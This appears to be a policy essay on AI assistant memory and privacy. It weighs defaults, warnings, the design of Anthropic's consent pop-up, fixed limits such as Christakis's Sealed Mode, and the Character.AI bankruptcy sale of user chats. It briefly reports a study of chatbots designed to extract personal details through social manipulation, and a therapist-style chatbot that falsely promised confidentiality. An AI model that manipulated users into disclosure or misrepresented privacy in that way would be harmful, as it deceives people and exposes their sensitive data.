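A tailored default is meant to give naive users a suitable setting without requiring them to understand it. New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice* argues that Sunstein is far too cautious about such defaults, because designers could fix some of the flaws that worry him. But designers would struggle to tailor a default for memory, because to work out that someone going through a divorce would be better off without it, the system would first have to know about the divorce. Sunstein doubts that tailored privacy settings are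 feasible for a new computer, because its owner has no track record yet.

Sunstein's partial solution is to base default settings on people's earlier privacy choices, so that someone who has always guarded their privacy gets a protective setting. This could work well for people who make such choices, but passive users have made none. If a provider treats their inaction as a preference for whatever setting they already had, it will repeat the original default. The provider would have to tailor their defaults by something cruder, such as age or the topic of the conversation. Anthropic's separate treatment of health is a step in that direction and requires no profile of the user.

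## Warning users and asking them to choose

Providers may be unable to tailor a default to each person, but they can always ask users what they want. Supporters of informed choice want the provider to explain plainly what it stores, at a moment when the user can act on it, and then let the user decide.

### The case for informed choice

People want different things from memory, so any single default will be wrong for many of them. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, cites a Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of US adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information. In a Deloitte survey from the same year, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. Some people probably belong to both groups, since someone can want advice about a biopsy without wanting the company to store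 the details.

The choice also seems to belong to the user. Whether better advice is worth a loss of privacy depends on a person's health, family, job and temperament, and adults make harder decisions without supervision. Someone with a complicated chronic illness may reasonably want the assistant to remember everything, while someone in a custody dispute may want it to remember nothing. If a company makes the same choice for both, it will override at least one of them. Dash and colleagues want designers to give users "real-time agency over how they are portrayed".

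Finally, a notice costs the provider little and leaves the product intact. If it turns out to be useless, users still have all the features they had before, which isn't true of a mistaken restriction. The main drawback is that notices take up users' attention, which is easy to overlook because it isn't an expense for any company.

Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) points out that few rules directly govern a chatbot that uses people's private fears to persuade them or sell them something. Even users who read everything are therefore often choosing on the basis of a company's promises, which the company can revise.

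### Six kinds of notice

"Warning" covers notices that reach the user at very different times. The table applies six of them to the user in the June example.

| Notice | Example | What the user could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time disclosure | A privacy notice at sign-up | Turn memory off, long before there is a biopsy to think about |
| Notice when a memory is saved | Claude's message after it saves something sensitive | Delete the note in March, while the conversation is fresh |
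| Sources behind an answer | ChatGPT's list below a reply | Discount the job advice in June, or delete the old chat |
| Message before sensitive text is sent | A panel that flags personal details | Reword the question or leave the biopsy out |
| Recurring reminder | A message every few hours in a companion chatbot | Pause, whatever the conversation is about at that point |
| Active choice | A sign-up screen with nothing selected | Say yes or no, with or without understanding the question |

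The list of sources is the only one of these that appears while the user is reading advice that the assistant's memory may have affected. Only the message shown before the user sends anything can keep the information from reaching the company, but it may also keep the assistant from giving useful help, because a user can't get advice about a biopsy without mentioning it.

Google's standing warning in Gemini tells users not to enter anything confidential, or anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, calls this a benchmark for transparency and reports nothing as prominent in the four other chatbots he compared. But he argues that such labels can't be enough while the product's fluent, personal manner encourages people to confide in it, and that they risk shifting the company's legal responsibilities to its users.

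### What made browser warnings work

The best field evidence on warnings comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data Chrome and Firefox collected from real users in May and June 2013, covering more than 25 million warnings. They measured how often people clicked through a warning and continued to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7% | 23% |
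| The site may be impersonating another one to steal passwords | 9% | 18% |
| The browser can't confirm that the connection is secure | 33% | 70% |

In both browsers, users turned back at more than three quarters of the warnings about malicious software and stolen passwords, which contradicts the common belief that everybody ignores warnings. But Chrome's users dismissed most of the warnings about insecure connections. Those warnings were often false alarms, caused by a careless website owner rather than an attacker. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a particular site, so its users saw the same warning less often. This may explain part of the gap between the browsers.

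*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that people paid less attention to warnings as they saw them again. Their attention partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment that followed, people saw permission warnings as they installed phone apps. They heeded the warnings much less by the end, though the decline was smaller when the warning changed its appearance each time.

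The timing of a warning also affects whether people heed it. In *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues showed people security messages at different points in a computer task. When the message interrupted people who were copying a confirmation code, 87% disregarded it. The researchers recommend waiting for a natural break, such as the end of a video. An assistant does roughly the opposite if it asks about memory while someone is describing a biopsy.

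*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt et al., 2015) describes a later redesign of Chrome's warning about insecure connections. Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the threat but reported that they failed. But they also made the safe option a prominent button and the unsafe one hard to find, and the share of people who turned back rose from about 30% to nearly 60%. So the new warning succeeded much as a default does, by protecting people without helping them make an informed choice.

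Designers of browser warnings could steer people toward going back, which was clearly safe and usually only a minor inconvenience. An assistant's memory settings offer no choice that is as clearly safe. Deleting a note about a biopsy might improve the assistant's later advice, or it might remove a useful sentence about health insurance. A designer who made "delete" the most prominent button would again be deciding for the user.

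In data from Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT saved 2,050 memory entries for 65 people, or about 32 each. If a notice had appeared every time, most people would probably have stopped reading them long before the last one. Only 7% of the entries contained information that EU law treats as especially sensitive, such as health or religion. Notices for those entries alone would have appeared about twice per person, which is rare enough that people might read them. These rough figures support Anthropic's approach of notifying users only about sensitive topics.

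### Cookie banners and the case against disclosure

A memory prompt is probably more like a cookie banner than a malware warning, because the risk is vague and the company asking benefits when users agree.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the consent banner on a German website in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors were most likely to interact with the banner when it appeared at the lower left of the screen. They agreed more often when asked a simple yes-or-no question than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and preselected boxes also strongly affected what they chose. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% would accept everything if nothing were preselected and they had to agree to each purpose separately.

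For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues collected the designs of 680 consent pop-ups from popular UK sites and found that 11.8% met the minimum requirements they derived from European law. They then tested eight designs on 40 people. Moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing detailed options there lowered it by 8 to 20. The sample was small, but the effects were in the same direction as in the much larger German experiments.

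If people had settled preferences, moving a button shouldn't change so many of their answers. A defender of informed choice can say that this is evidence only against badly designed banners, and that regulators could require two equally prominent buttons. That would help, and Utz and colleagues call for clearer rules on how companies obtain consent. But even a neutral banner requires people to decide, on every site they visit, about something they rarely think about.

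In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the US law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails across mortgages, medicine, privacy and many other areas, for reasons much more basic than poor design. Lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people. But it works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies present them well, and people read, understand and use them, and usually at least one of these steps fails. Each disclosure may be reasonable by itself, but people face too many to attend to them all. Simplifying the text doesn't solve this, because the subjects themselves are still complicated.

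The two law professors' argument is strongest against one-time disclosures and weaker against rare messages that appear at the moment of danger, as the malware warnings show. A notice about memory could take either form, though the professors would presumably expect legislators to make the rare messages frequent.

### A privacy panel inside a chatbot

There is much less evidence from chatbots themselves. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students work with a simulated ChatGPT. The tasks included summarizing emails and searching a housing contract, and the researchers had planted details such as social security numbers in the documents. They didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy.

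In the first session, the students used the ordinary interface. Eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information, and nobody opened the settings for training or memory. In the second session, a panel appeared when a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details. The panel listed each detail with options to remove it, make it more general, or replace it with fake information. It also included shortcuts to the training and memory settings.

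Nine students tried to send flagged details. Three anonymized all of them, five anonymized some, and one sent everything unchanged. Five students used at least one of the two settings; four turned off training and two turned off memory. That is a big change from the first session. The panel was well timed and made the safe action easy, which are two of the features that helped in browsers.

The details are less encouraging. The panel could not flag bank account or insurance numbers. Four students noticed such details or suspected they were there but did nothing about them, and only one actively looked for more. Another student stopped anonymizing after turning off training and memory. So a warning that covers some risks may make people less careful about the others. One student said of training, "I would opt out of this", but left it on after reading the description, which copied OpenAI's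 wording.

Most students wanted to keep memory on because it saved effort and they expected better answers. That may have been sensible. But the two who turned it off did not seem to expect the chatbot to forget earlier messages in the same conversation. This was partly because of the simulation, whose "memory" was just the last seven messages and worked differently from the real feature.

The panel session always came second, so practice or guessing the study's purpose could explain some of the change. The students were also young, technically trained and working with other people's invented data. The panel did not flag health information, as a user with a biopsy would need it to. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports on a similar panel and concludes that such tools could gradually teach people about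 privacy. A single session can't show whether people would still read the panel after seeing it many times.

Making users aware of privacy risks may also affect what they disclose less than one would hope. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment with chatbots designed to extract personal details. The most effective chatbots used reciprocal social strategies, which also kept users' awareness of the risk low. The researchers found a significant gap between how aware people were of privacy risks and what they disclosed.

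### Rewriting the message instead

Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what memory ChatGPT might create from a message, alerts the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a version that doesn't describe the user. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers built it from openly available language models, using examples from five users' data. They tested the rewriting on about 36 messages with two versions of the tool, one trained further on the examples and one given only a few of them in its instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged 94% of the trained version's rewrites and all of the other version's to be less revealing than the originals. Two of the researchers reached similar results and also judged that the answers remained as useful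 in 87% and 91% of cases.

This shows that the rewriting can work, but not that people would accept the suggestions, because no users took part in the test. The messages may also have been easy to rewrite without making the answers worse. ChatGPT's answers stayed similar even when the researchers removed the earlier conversation, so personal history seems to have mattered little. It matters a lot in the June example, where rewriting the message as "What should someone consider before leaving a job?" protects the user's privacy but loses the advice about the divorce.

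The tool could also interrupt people constantly. When the researchers prepared their data, GPT-4o found personal information and wrote alternatives for at least 12,784 of 22,971 messages, or 56%. These messages came from conversations in which ChatGPT had saved a memory, so they were probably more personal than most. Still, people would soon ignore a tool that raised alerts that often. The tool could rewrite messages without asking, but then it would no longer be warning users.

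### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some US states already require recurring notices for companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires a notice where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and for users the operator knows to be minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. (EU law has its own duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.)

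Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that reminding users they are talking to a machine could harm them. Most people who seek out a companion chatbot already know what it is. Some confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder may not reduce their attachment. For someone isolated, being reminded that their main source of support is not a person might make them feel more alone.

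This argument draws on related research rather than a trial of the reminders, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. A confused user or a young teenager might well benefit. But the reminder corrects a mistaken belief that many of the people legislators worry about don't hold, and better wording can't fix that. A reminder about memory would at least address something people do get wrong, though if it appeared every three hours it would lose their attention, as permission warnings on phones do.

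### Anthropic asks everyone

In August 2025 Anthropic asked every existing user of its consumer plans a question about training. This is a useful test of asking everybody because the company had to reach people who never open the settings, though the question didn't concern memory.

Anthropic announced new terms to Claude users in a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a small switch, already on, next to a line beginning "You can help". BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* explained that users who didn't want their chats used for training had to turn the switch off and then press "Accept". Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that the option was also on by default for new users when they signed up.

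Anthropic presented the change as a new choice in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). It argued that the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning and make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations. It promised to filter or obscure sensitive data and said users could change their minds at any time. Existing users had until September 28 to decide, a deadline Anthropic later extended to October 8. After that, they could not keep using Claude without choosing. People who allowed training also agreed to let Anthropic keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

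The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* calls the design manipulative, arguing that it encourages quick, unthinking acceptance. (A dark pattern is an interface that steers people toward a choice they might not otherwise make.) The article also argues that preselected boxes are not valid consent under EU law. That objection depends on whether Anthropic needed consent. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that the new policy cites the company's "legitimate interest", a legal ground separate from consent.

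Stanford HAI called the change "quiet", which seems unfair because Anthropic emailed its users, showed them a pop-up and eventually made them respond before continuing. Christakis counts this among the more visible opt-outs in the five chatbots he studied. OpenAI, by contrast, had trained on chats by default from early on, without a similar prompt that every user had to answer.

The screen was visible, but it did not offer a fully active choice, because it made people respond with an answer already selected. Someone who pressed the obvious button without reading agreed to training and to five years of storage, and their click looks the same as that of a person who read the text and wanted to help. The cookie experiments give good reason to think that this design produced many more acceptances than two equal buttons would have, though how many more is unknown. Anthropic could have shown the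 same explanation with nothing selected, and it would then have learned what its users wanted, or at least what they said they wanted without a preselected answer.

Users of the other chatbots mostly had to find the setting themselves. This is how Christakis found training on consumer chats in February 2026:

| Chatbot | Training by default | What complicates opting out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Rating a reply can still release the whole conversation for training |
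| Gemini | On while "Keep activity" is on | Turning it off also stops the normal saving of chats |
| Claude | On | The same choice decides how long Anthropic keeps the data |
| Grok | On | Rating a reply has the same effect as in ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek | Allowed by its policy, but the default is unclear | The policy mentions an opt-out without clearly describing where it is |

A timely notice could address the risk created by the exception for ratings. Someone who has turned training off may press the thumbs-up button without knowing that the conversation can then be used for training. A short message at that moment would be rare, relevant and easy to act on. Christakis would go further and stop the click from overriding the setting, which would also protect people who ignore the message.

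Claude users who pressed "Accept" too fast can turn training off later, but this undoes only part of the decision. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company then leaves both new and stored chats out of future training. It does not remove stored chats from training that has already begun or from finished models, and it may still use conversations flagged by its safety systems to improve those systems. A user who accepted in September and understood the setting only in December could therefore have been too late to keep some chats out of training.

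## Limits that no setting removes

Supporters of architectural limits want many more protections like the one Christakis proposes for thumbs-up ratings, which would work whether or not the user had read a message. A fuse cuts off the current even if nobody in the house understands electricity, and a seat belt, once fastened, protects passengers who know nothing about the physics of a crash. If they protected only people who understood the danger, they would fail those who need them most.

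Only users who already understand the risks of memory will look for the settings that control it. Some therefore argue that the provider should remove risks that are serious and hard to notice from the product. The argument is weaker for mistakes that users catch themselves, such as when the assistant suggests a recipe for a diet they gave up last year.

Christakis distinguishes promise-based privacy, which depends on policies and settings that a company can revise, from constraint-based privacy, which depends on technical and organizational limits on what staff and systems can do. Advertising shows why the difference matters. In May 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort for OpenAI. The company began testing ads in ChatGPT 21 months later. Altman had only stated a preference, but users had nothing firmer to rely on.

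### Seven limits and their costs

| Limit | What it could prevent for the user with the biopsy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No storage of sensitive categories | The biopsy becoming a note at all | No reminder in June that health insurance can depend on the job |
| Expiry dates | An old medical worry affecting new advice | The system forgets permanent facts, such as an allergy, unless it treats them differently |
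| Memory confined to one project or subject | The medical chat affecting the career chat | Worse advice on questions that cross subjects |
| Retrieval only when a stored fact bears on the question | The divorce coming up in a request for a recipe | The system misses connections that aren't obvious |
| No memory in advice on health, money or politics | Financial advice slanted by a profile | Generic answers where personal facts can matter most |
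| Processing the provider cannot read | Staff, advertisers or a later owner reading about the biopsy | Harder safety monitoring and more complicated engineering |
| Session limits | A whole night of anxious questions | The limit may cut off someone who needs help |

To avoid storing sensitive information, the system checks each proposed note against a list of forbidden subjects before saving it, as Claude does with immigration status. The check has to be part of the software, since Dash and colleagues found health entries in ChatGPT's memory despite OpenAI's stated policy. It also has to cover chat retrieval and background summaries. If the system doesn't save "had a biopsy" but can still retrieve passages from the March chat, the information remains available. A background summary saying that the user has had a stressful spring could make the job advice cautious without any mention of illness.

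With expiry dates, the system deletes each note after a set period. If a note about the biopsy lasted 60 days, it would be gone by June, and it would do no harm if the user never reported a clear result. But the first note about a chronic illness often looks like a note about a passing scare, so the system can't easily tell which facts should last. Expiry dates also tend to have exceptions. According to Christakis, Anthropic removes deleted chats within 30 days but can keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven.

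Confining memory can mean blocking information in both directions or only one. In ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats inside a project cannot draw on chats outside it, or the reverse. OpenAI says locked chats can use regular memory, but new messages in them do not personalize regular chats while the lock is on. Users have to set up both themselves. To make confinement a fixed limit, the provider would have to sort conversations by subject automatically, but many cover several subjects, as when a question about a job is also about money, a marriage and perhaps an illness.

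ChatGPT already looks for stored context only when it is likely to improve a reply. A stricter system could use a stored fact only when it changes the right answer. That rule would probably have kept the name of Willison's home town out of his picture of a dog, and it might reduce sycophancy by leaving out notes about what the user likes to hear. But it wouldn't reliably keep the biopsy out of the job advice, because health is relevant to a decision that affects insurance. The same note can lead to both a useful reminder and overly cautious advice, and a relevance test can't allow the first while preventing the second.

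A ban on memory in certain subjects avoids that problem by giving everyone an answer based only on the current conversation. The ban would have to cover web searches too, because ChatGPT can use memories to word a search query, and a tailored query could bring the user's profile back into the answer. Such a ban makes the most sense for politics, because the facts about a budget are the same whatever the user believes, and the user may not notice a reply that leans toward those beliefs. It makes the least sense for health, where someone with kidney disease who asks about painkillers needs an answer that takes the disease into account. A provider could compromise by using facts the user stated, such as a diagnosis, and excluding traits the system inferred, such as anxiety.

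Christakis points to two existing systems that let a model process a user's question without letting the provider read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, sends AI requests to specially secured servers that do not keep the data or make it accessible to Apple, and outsiders can verify the software. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, launched in 2025, uses hardware that isolates the computation so that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read the messages.

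These systems protect the user from the company but not from bad advice, because the model still receives everything. They also delete each request after answering it. An assistant with memory would need to store its notes on the user's device or encrypt them with a key that only the user holds. A user who lost the key could lose the notes. Christakis accepts that strong encryption makes safety monitoring harder.

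Session limits end or pause a conversation after a set time. They matter mostly for companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Customers typically spend an average of two hours a day there, according to a US Justice Department court filing cited in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). A limit would interrupt that habit, although users could move to another chatbot. It would also treat a person in distress the same way as someone finishing a tax return. If memory is on, a break has less effect than it seems to, because the chatbot can draw on the last session in the next one.

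### Sealed Mode

Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, combines several of these limits in Sealed Mode, the central proposal of his March 2026 study. Sealed Mode would be a separate, clearly labelled part of an assistant, such as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode". Christakis starts with health because people already treat chatbots as confidential health advisers, but he thinks the approach could extend to legal advice.

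In Sealed Mode, the provider would not train on conversations, show ads or use what people typed to select ads elsewhere. It would keep conversations only for a short period, for security checks, and then delete them. Staff could not select conversations for routine quality reviews. They could read one only in exceptional cases that met set criteria, and the system would record each access in a log that nobody could alter. Independent reviewers would periodically examine the pattern of access.

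Sealed Mode would still allow some personalization. If the user explicitly agreed, the assistant could keep a health profile with an age range, conditions, medications and allergies. It could use the profile only inside Sealed Mode, and the user could view or delete it at any time. A temporary chat lacks this continuity, which matters in a long illness. Providers also rarely promise to keep staff from reading temporary chats.

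One objection to Sealed Mode is that people would use it to hide abusive or illegal activity. Christakis would have the assistant answer only questions about health and wellbeing in this mode and redirect the rest. Automated checks could still look for signs such as an imminent threat of self-harm, and staff could step in when the danger was severe. But the limit on subjects means that a user who asked whether to quit their job might be redirected, even if they were mainly worried about paying for treatment.

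Christakis leaves much of the engineering to providers. At a minimum, they would store sealed conversations separately, encrypt them and control who could open them. A stronger version would use processing like Apple's. Under the minimum version, a provider could still read the conversations, and users would have to trust it to follow its own access rules.

Sealed Mode is opt-in, but its limits are fixed. Once users enter it, the protections hold whether or not they understand them. But a naive user who types about a biopsy in an ordinary chat gets no protection, and people who wrongly believe that every chat is confidential have no reason to look for a special mode.

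ChatGPT Health suggests a partial solution. OpenAI launched it as a separate space for health questions in January 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). The assistant may offer to move a health question there from the main chat, as OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health* explains. This offer reaches people who didn't know the space existed. If the assistant moved health questions automatically, the protection would be much closer to an architectural limit, but the user would already have sent the first message in an ordinary chat.

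### Limits for minors

Providers already accept fixed limits for teenagers that they would hesitate to impose on adults. In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company calling its measures "extraordinary steps" and more conservative in many respects than those of its peers. The company was under pressure to act. Megan Garcia had sued it in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide, alleging that a manipulative chatbot had reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The parties have since settled.

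Other restrictions leave more to families. In ChatGPT, a parent or guardian who has linked a teenager's account can manage its memory controls. This helps if the parent understands memory better than the teenager does, which isn't a safe assumption. (EU law has separate protections for minors.)

All these limits depend on knowing who is a minor. A birthday typed at sign-up is easy to fake, so some providers use age prediction, which estimates a user's age from how they use their account. OpenAI announced such a system for ChatGPT in September 2025 and said it would treat users as under 18 when their age was uncertain. Age prediction doesn't depend on teenagers being honest about their age or understanding the system. But it has to profile adults too, and an adult mistaken for a teenager may have to provide proof of age to get the full service back.

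Character.AI's limit ended the conversations but did not remove all the data from earlier ones, and a year later the company was trying to sell its records.

### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Users had some reason to believe that their chats would stay private. The company's privacy policy included the words "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". When two consumer groups tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Even a close reading of the policy would not have settled whether chats could be sold. The Justice Department's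 bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories.

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling Character.AI users' data, but the company's template sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On November 16, the company signed a $10 million opening deal with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed three days earlier. Rijo's follow-up, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that Character.AI's statements in the contract about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed. The deal also depended on a court order allowing users' chats to move without further consent.

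In late November, forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale would cover the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). It would also include IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow the old privacy policies or honour deletion requests. The attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. A privacy ombudsman, whom the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) calls an independent watchdog, was already reviewing the plan.

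Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running, and user information will move with it so that people can still reach their characters and old chats. That benefits users, many of whom would presumably hate to lose them. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

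The exclusion protects minors much better than the original terms did, but it may miss those who gave a false age. The sale also includes the company's AI models. Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, and Jones warns that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The US Federal Trade Commission has previously ordered companies to destroy models as well as data, including in a 2022 case against the weight-loss company WW International over its children's app, Kurbo.

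A company's promise about stored data lasts only as long as the company does, unless a court holds the next owner to it. A buyer can't acquire chats that the company never stored, but Character.AI had to store something because users came back to continue their conversations. If each user had held the key to their own encrypted history, a new owner could probably have kept the service running without being able to read the old chats.

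The same risk applies to assistants with memory. A ban on sensitive notes would do little to protect users if the company were sold and still held the original chats. Notes could increase the risk, because a buyer could learn about the biopsy and the divorce from two short sentences instead of reading hundreds of conversations.

### Who gets to overrule the user

Fixed limits can be criticized as paternalistic. A ban on health notes would overrule an adult with a chronic illness who understands the risks and wants the assistant to keep the notes. It would restrict that person because other people don't understand how the assistant's memory works, which is an uncomfortable justification.

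Many of these limits restrict the company more than the user. If staff can't read medical chats and a new owner can't buy them, very few users lose anything they wanted. A ban on advertising is harder to judge, because ads can pay for a free service. Some limits also protect third parties. Notes about a divorce, for example, describe a spouse who may never have used the assistant or agreed to anything. The charge of paternalism applies mostly to bans on storing or using information that the user wants remembered. Supporters of those bans have to admit that they are giving up a benefit to one person for the safety of another.

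Limits on memory may be especially hard on disabled users. Someone who types with difficulty, or who forgets things after a brain injury, may need memory far more than the average user. Custom instructions, a ChatGPT feature where users write what the assistant should know about them, could replace some of the lost notes, but writing them takes effort and foresight. A provider could also let people lift a limit after answering a few questions about how memory works. That would respect informed users but turn away some of the people who find reading and writing hardest. Christakis's health profile is a better compromise because it keeps the useful facts but restricts where they can go.

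Mistakes in classification are harder to avoid. The word "biopsy" is easy to recognize, but a note that someone has stopped drinking wine could suggest a pregnancy, a religious conversion, alcoholism or nothing at all. Even a fairly accurate filter would block many harmless notes. Suppose it caught 90% of sensitive notes and wrongly blocked 5% of the others. In the data from Dash and colleagues, about 7% of entries were especially sensitive. At that rate, out of 1,000 notes, the filter would block 63 of the 70 sensitive ones and about 47 of the others, so more than two in five blocked notes would be mistakes. A provider could accept such errors for passport numbers, which an assistant rarely needs, but they would be much more damaging for allergies.

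Providers may also choose limits that cost them little, such as not storing criminal records, over expensive ones, such as giving up ads or training data. OpenAI has accepted one expensive limit. According to *Health in ChatGPT*, it does not use connected medical records, or conversations that draw on them, for training or ad targeting, whatever the user's training setting. Someone who types about a biopsy without connecting any records may not get the same protection.

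The separation around ChatGPT Health appears to have been less durable. *ChatGPT introduces dedicated Health experience for personal wellness support* reports that, at launch, information from ordinary chats could sometimes inform a health answer, but health data never informed ordinary chats. Under OpenAI's *Health privacy policy*, conversations that use Health can create memories that personalize future chats if the user has memory on. The policy is undated, but it fits the more recent design, in which ChatGPT uses connected health data whenever it is relevant. A redesign can still remove a limit that no user can switch off, and users who relied on it would have to notice the change.

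Christakis therefore wants someone outside the company to be able to verify the limits. Providers could declare that they comply, which is quick but hard to check. A technical standard would allow audits but take time to develop. Certification by a regulator would have the most authority, although it might fall behind products that change every few months.

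## What users understand about assistant memory

Whether users need protections they can't switch off depends partly on how well they can protect themselves. People who favour controls and notices tend to assume that most users can, while those who favour opt-in or fixed limits doubt it. Researchers have studied this question by asking users what they believe and by examining what assistants stored.

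### Four beliefs about memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly about ChatGPT. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text and adding it to the context.) Participants gave four accounts of how memory works. The user in the June example could handle the biopsy differently in March depending on which account they believed.

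| Belief | What the user might do in March | What the user would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lasts for one chat | Describe the biopsy freely, then close the chat | The biopsy can still affect the advice in June |
| Chats become part of the model's training data | Turn off training and feel safe | Memory has its own switch and stays on |
| The system picks out and summarizes what matters | Expect a note about the biopsy and look for it | The note gives no sign of when it affects an answer |
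| "I don't know how it works" | Leave the settings alone | The default decides |

The riskiest mistake is probably believing that memory lasts for only one chat, because it makes people feel safe. Some participants acted on this belief by opening a new chat when the assistant got stuck on a bad instruction. This often works because the old conversation is no longer in the context, which seems to confirm the belief. The belief that chats are used for training is partly right, because by default they often are. But it leads people to worry about strangers seeing their secrets, when the more immediate effect of their chats is on the next answer they get.

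Participants who described memory as an active summarizer came closest to the truth, and many of them had some technical background. But participants of every background said they were unsure. One had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another, whom the paper calls an AI researcher, had never used the feature. This person was 19 and listed high school as their highest education, so the example is weaker evidence about experts than the label suggests.

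All the participants were between 19 and 27, and most were students. They were probably better placed than the average person to understand memory, which makes their confusion more telling. But some of their mistakes may have accurately described products they knew. Two listed only ChatGPT 3.5, which many people used before memory existed, and until 2024 ChatGPT did start each chat afresh. A user's correct understanding of an assistant can become outdated when the company changes it.

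Other users expect an assistant to remember past conversations when it can't. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied public logs of a free chatbot that kept nothing between conversations. They used language models to screen 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, then reviewed the likely cases themselves. In 450 conversations, the user seemed to expect something the chatbot couldn't do, and in eight of those, the user seemed to expect it to remember an earlier session. One user explained that their laptop had died during a previous conversation. The chatbot replied, "Would you like to continue our conversation?", although it had no access to the earlier one.

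These logs can't show how common it is to believe that the chatbot remembers earlier chats, so the small count of eight doesn't mean the belief is rare. The belief appears in the logs only when someone mentions an earlier chat, and the opposite mistake, expecting the chatbot to forget, doesn't appear at all.

Even people who know that ChatGPT remembers things can misjudge what it has kept. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. Compared with human memory, they saw ChatGPT's as detailed, accurate, unemotional and unable to forget. The belief that it is accurate could itself do harm, because someone who trusts the assistant's memory has little reason to check whether a note about a pending biopsy is still true.

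Surprise doesn't always mean that people object, though. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, used the chat histories of 18 regular ChatGPT users to infer things the users had never stated. The participants reviewed 215 of these inferences and reacted with more curiosity than distress. Most participants found at least one inference uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or because they saw no reason for the system to know it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the assistant's provider using them.

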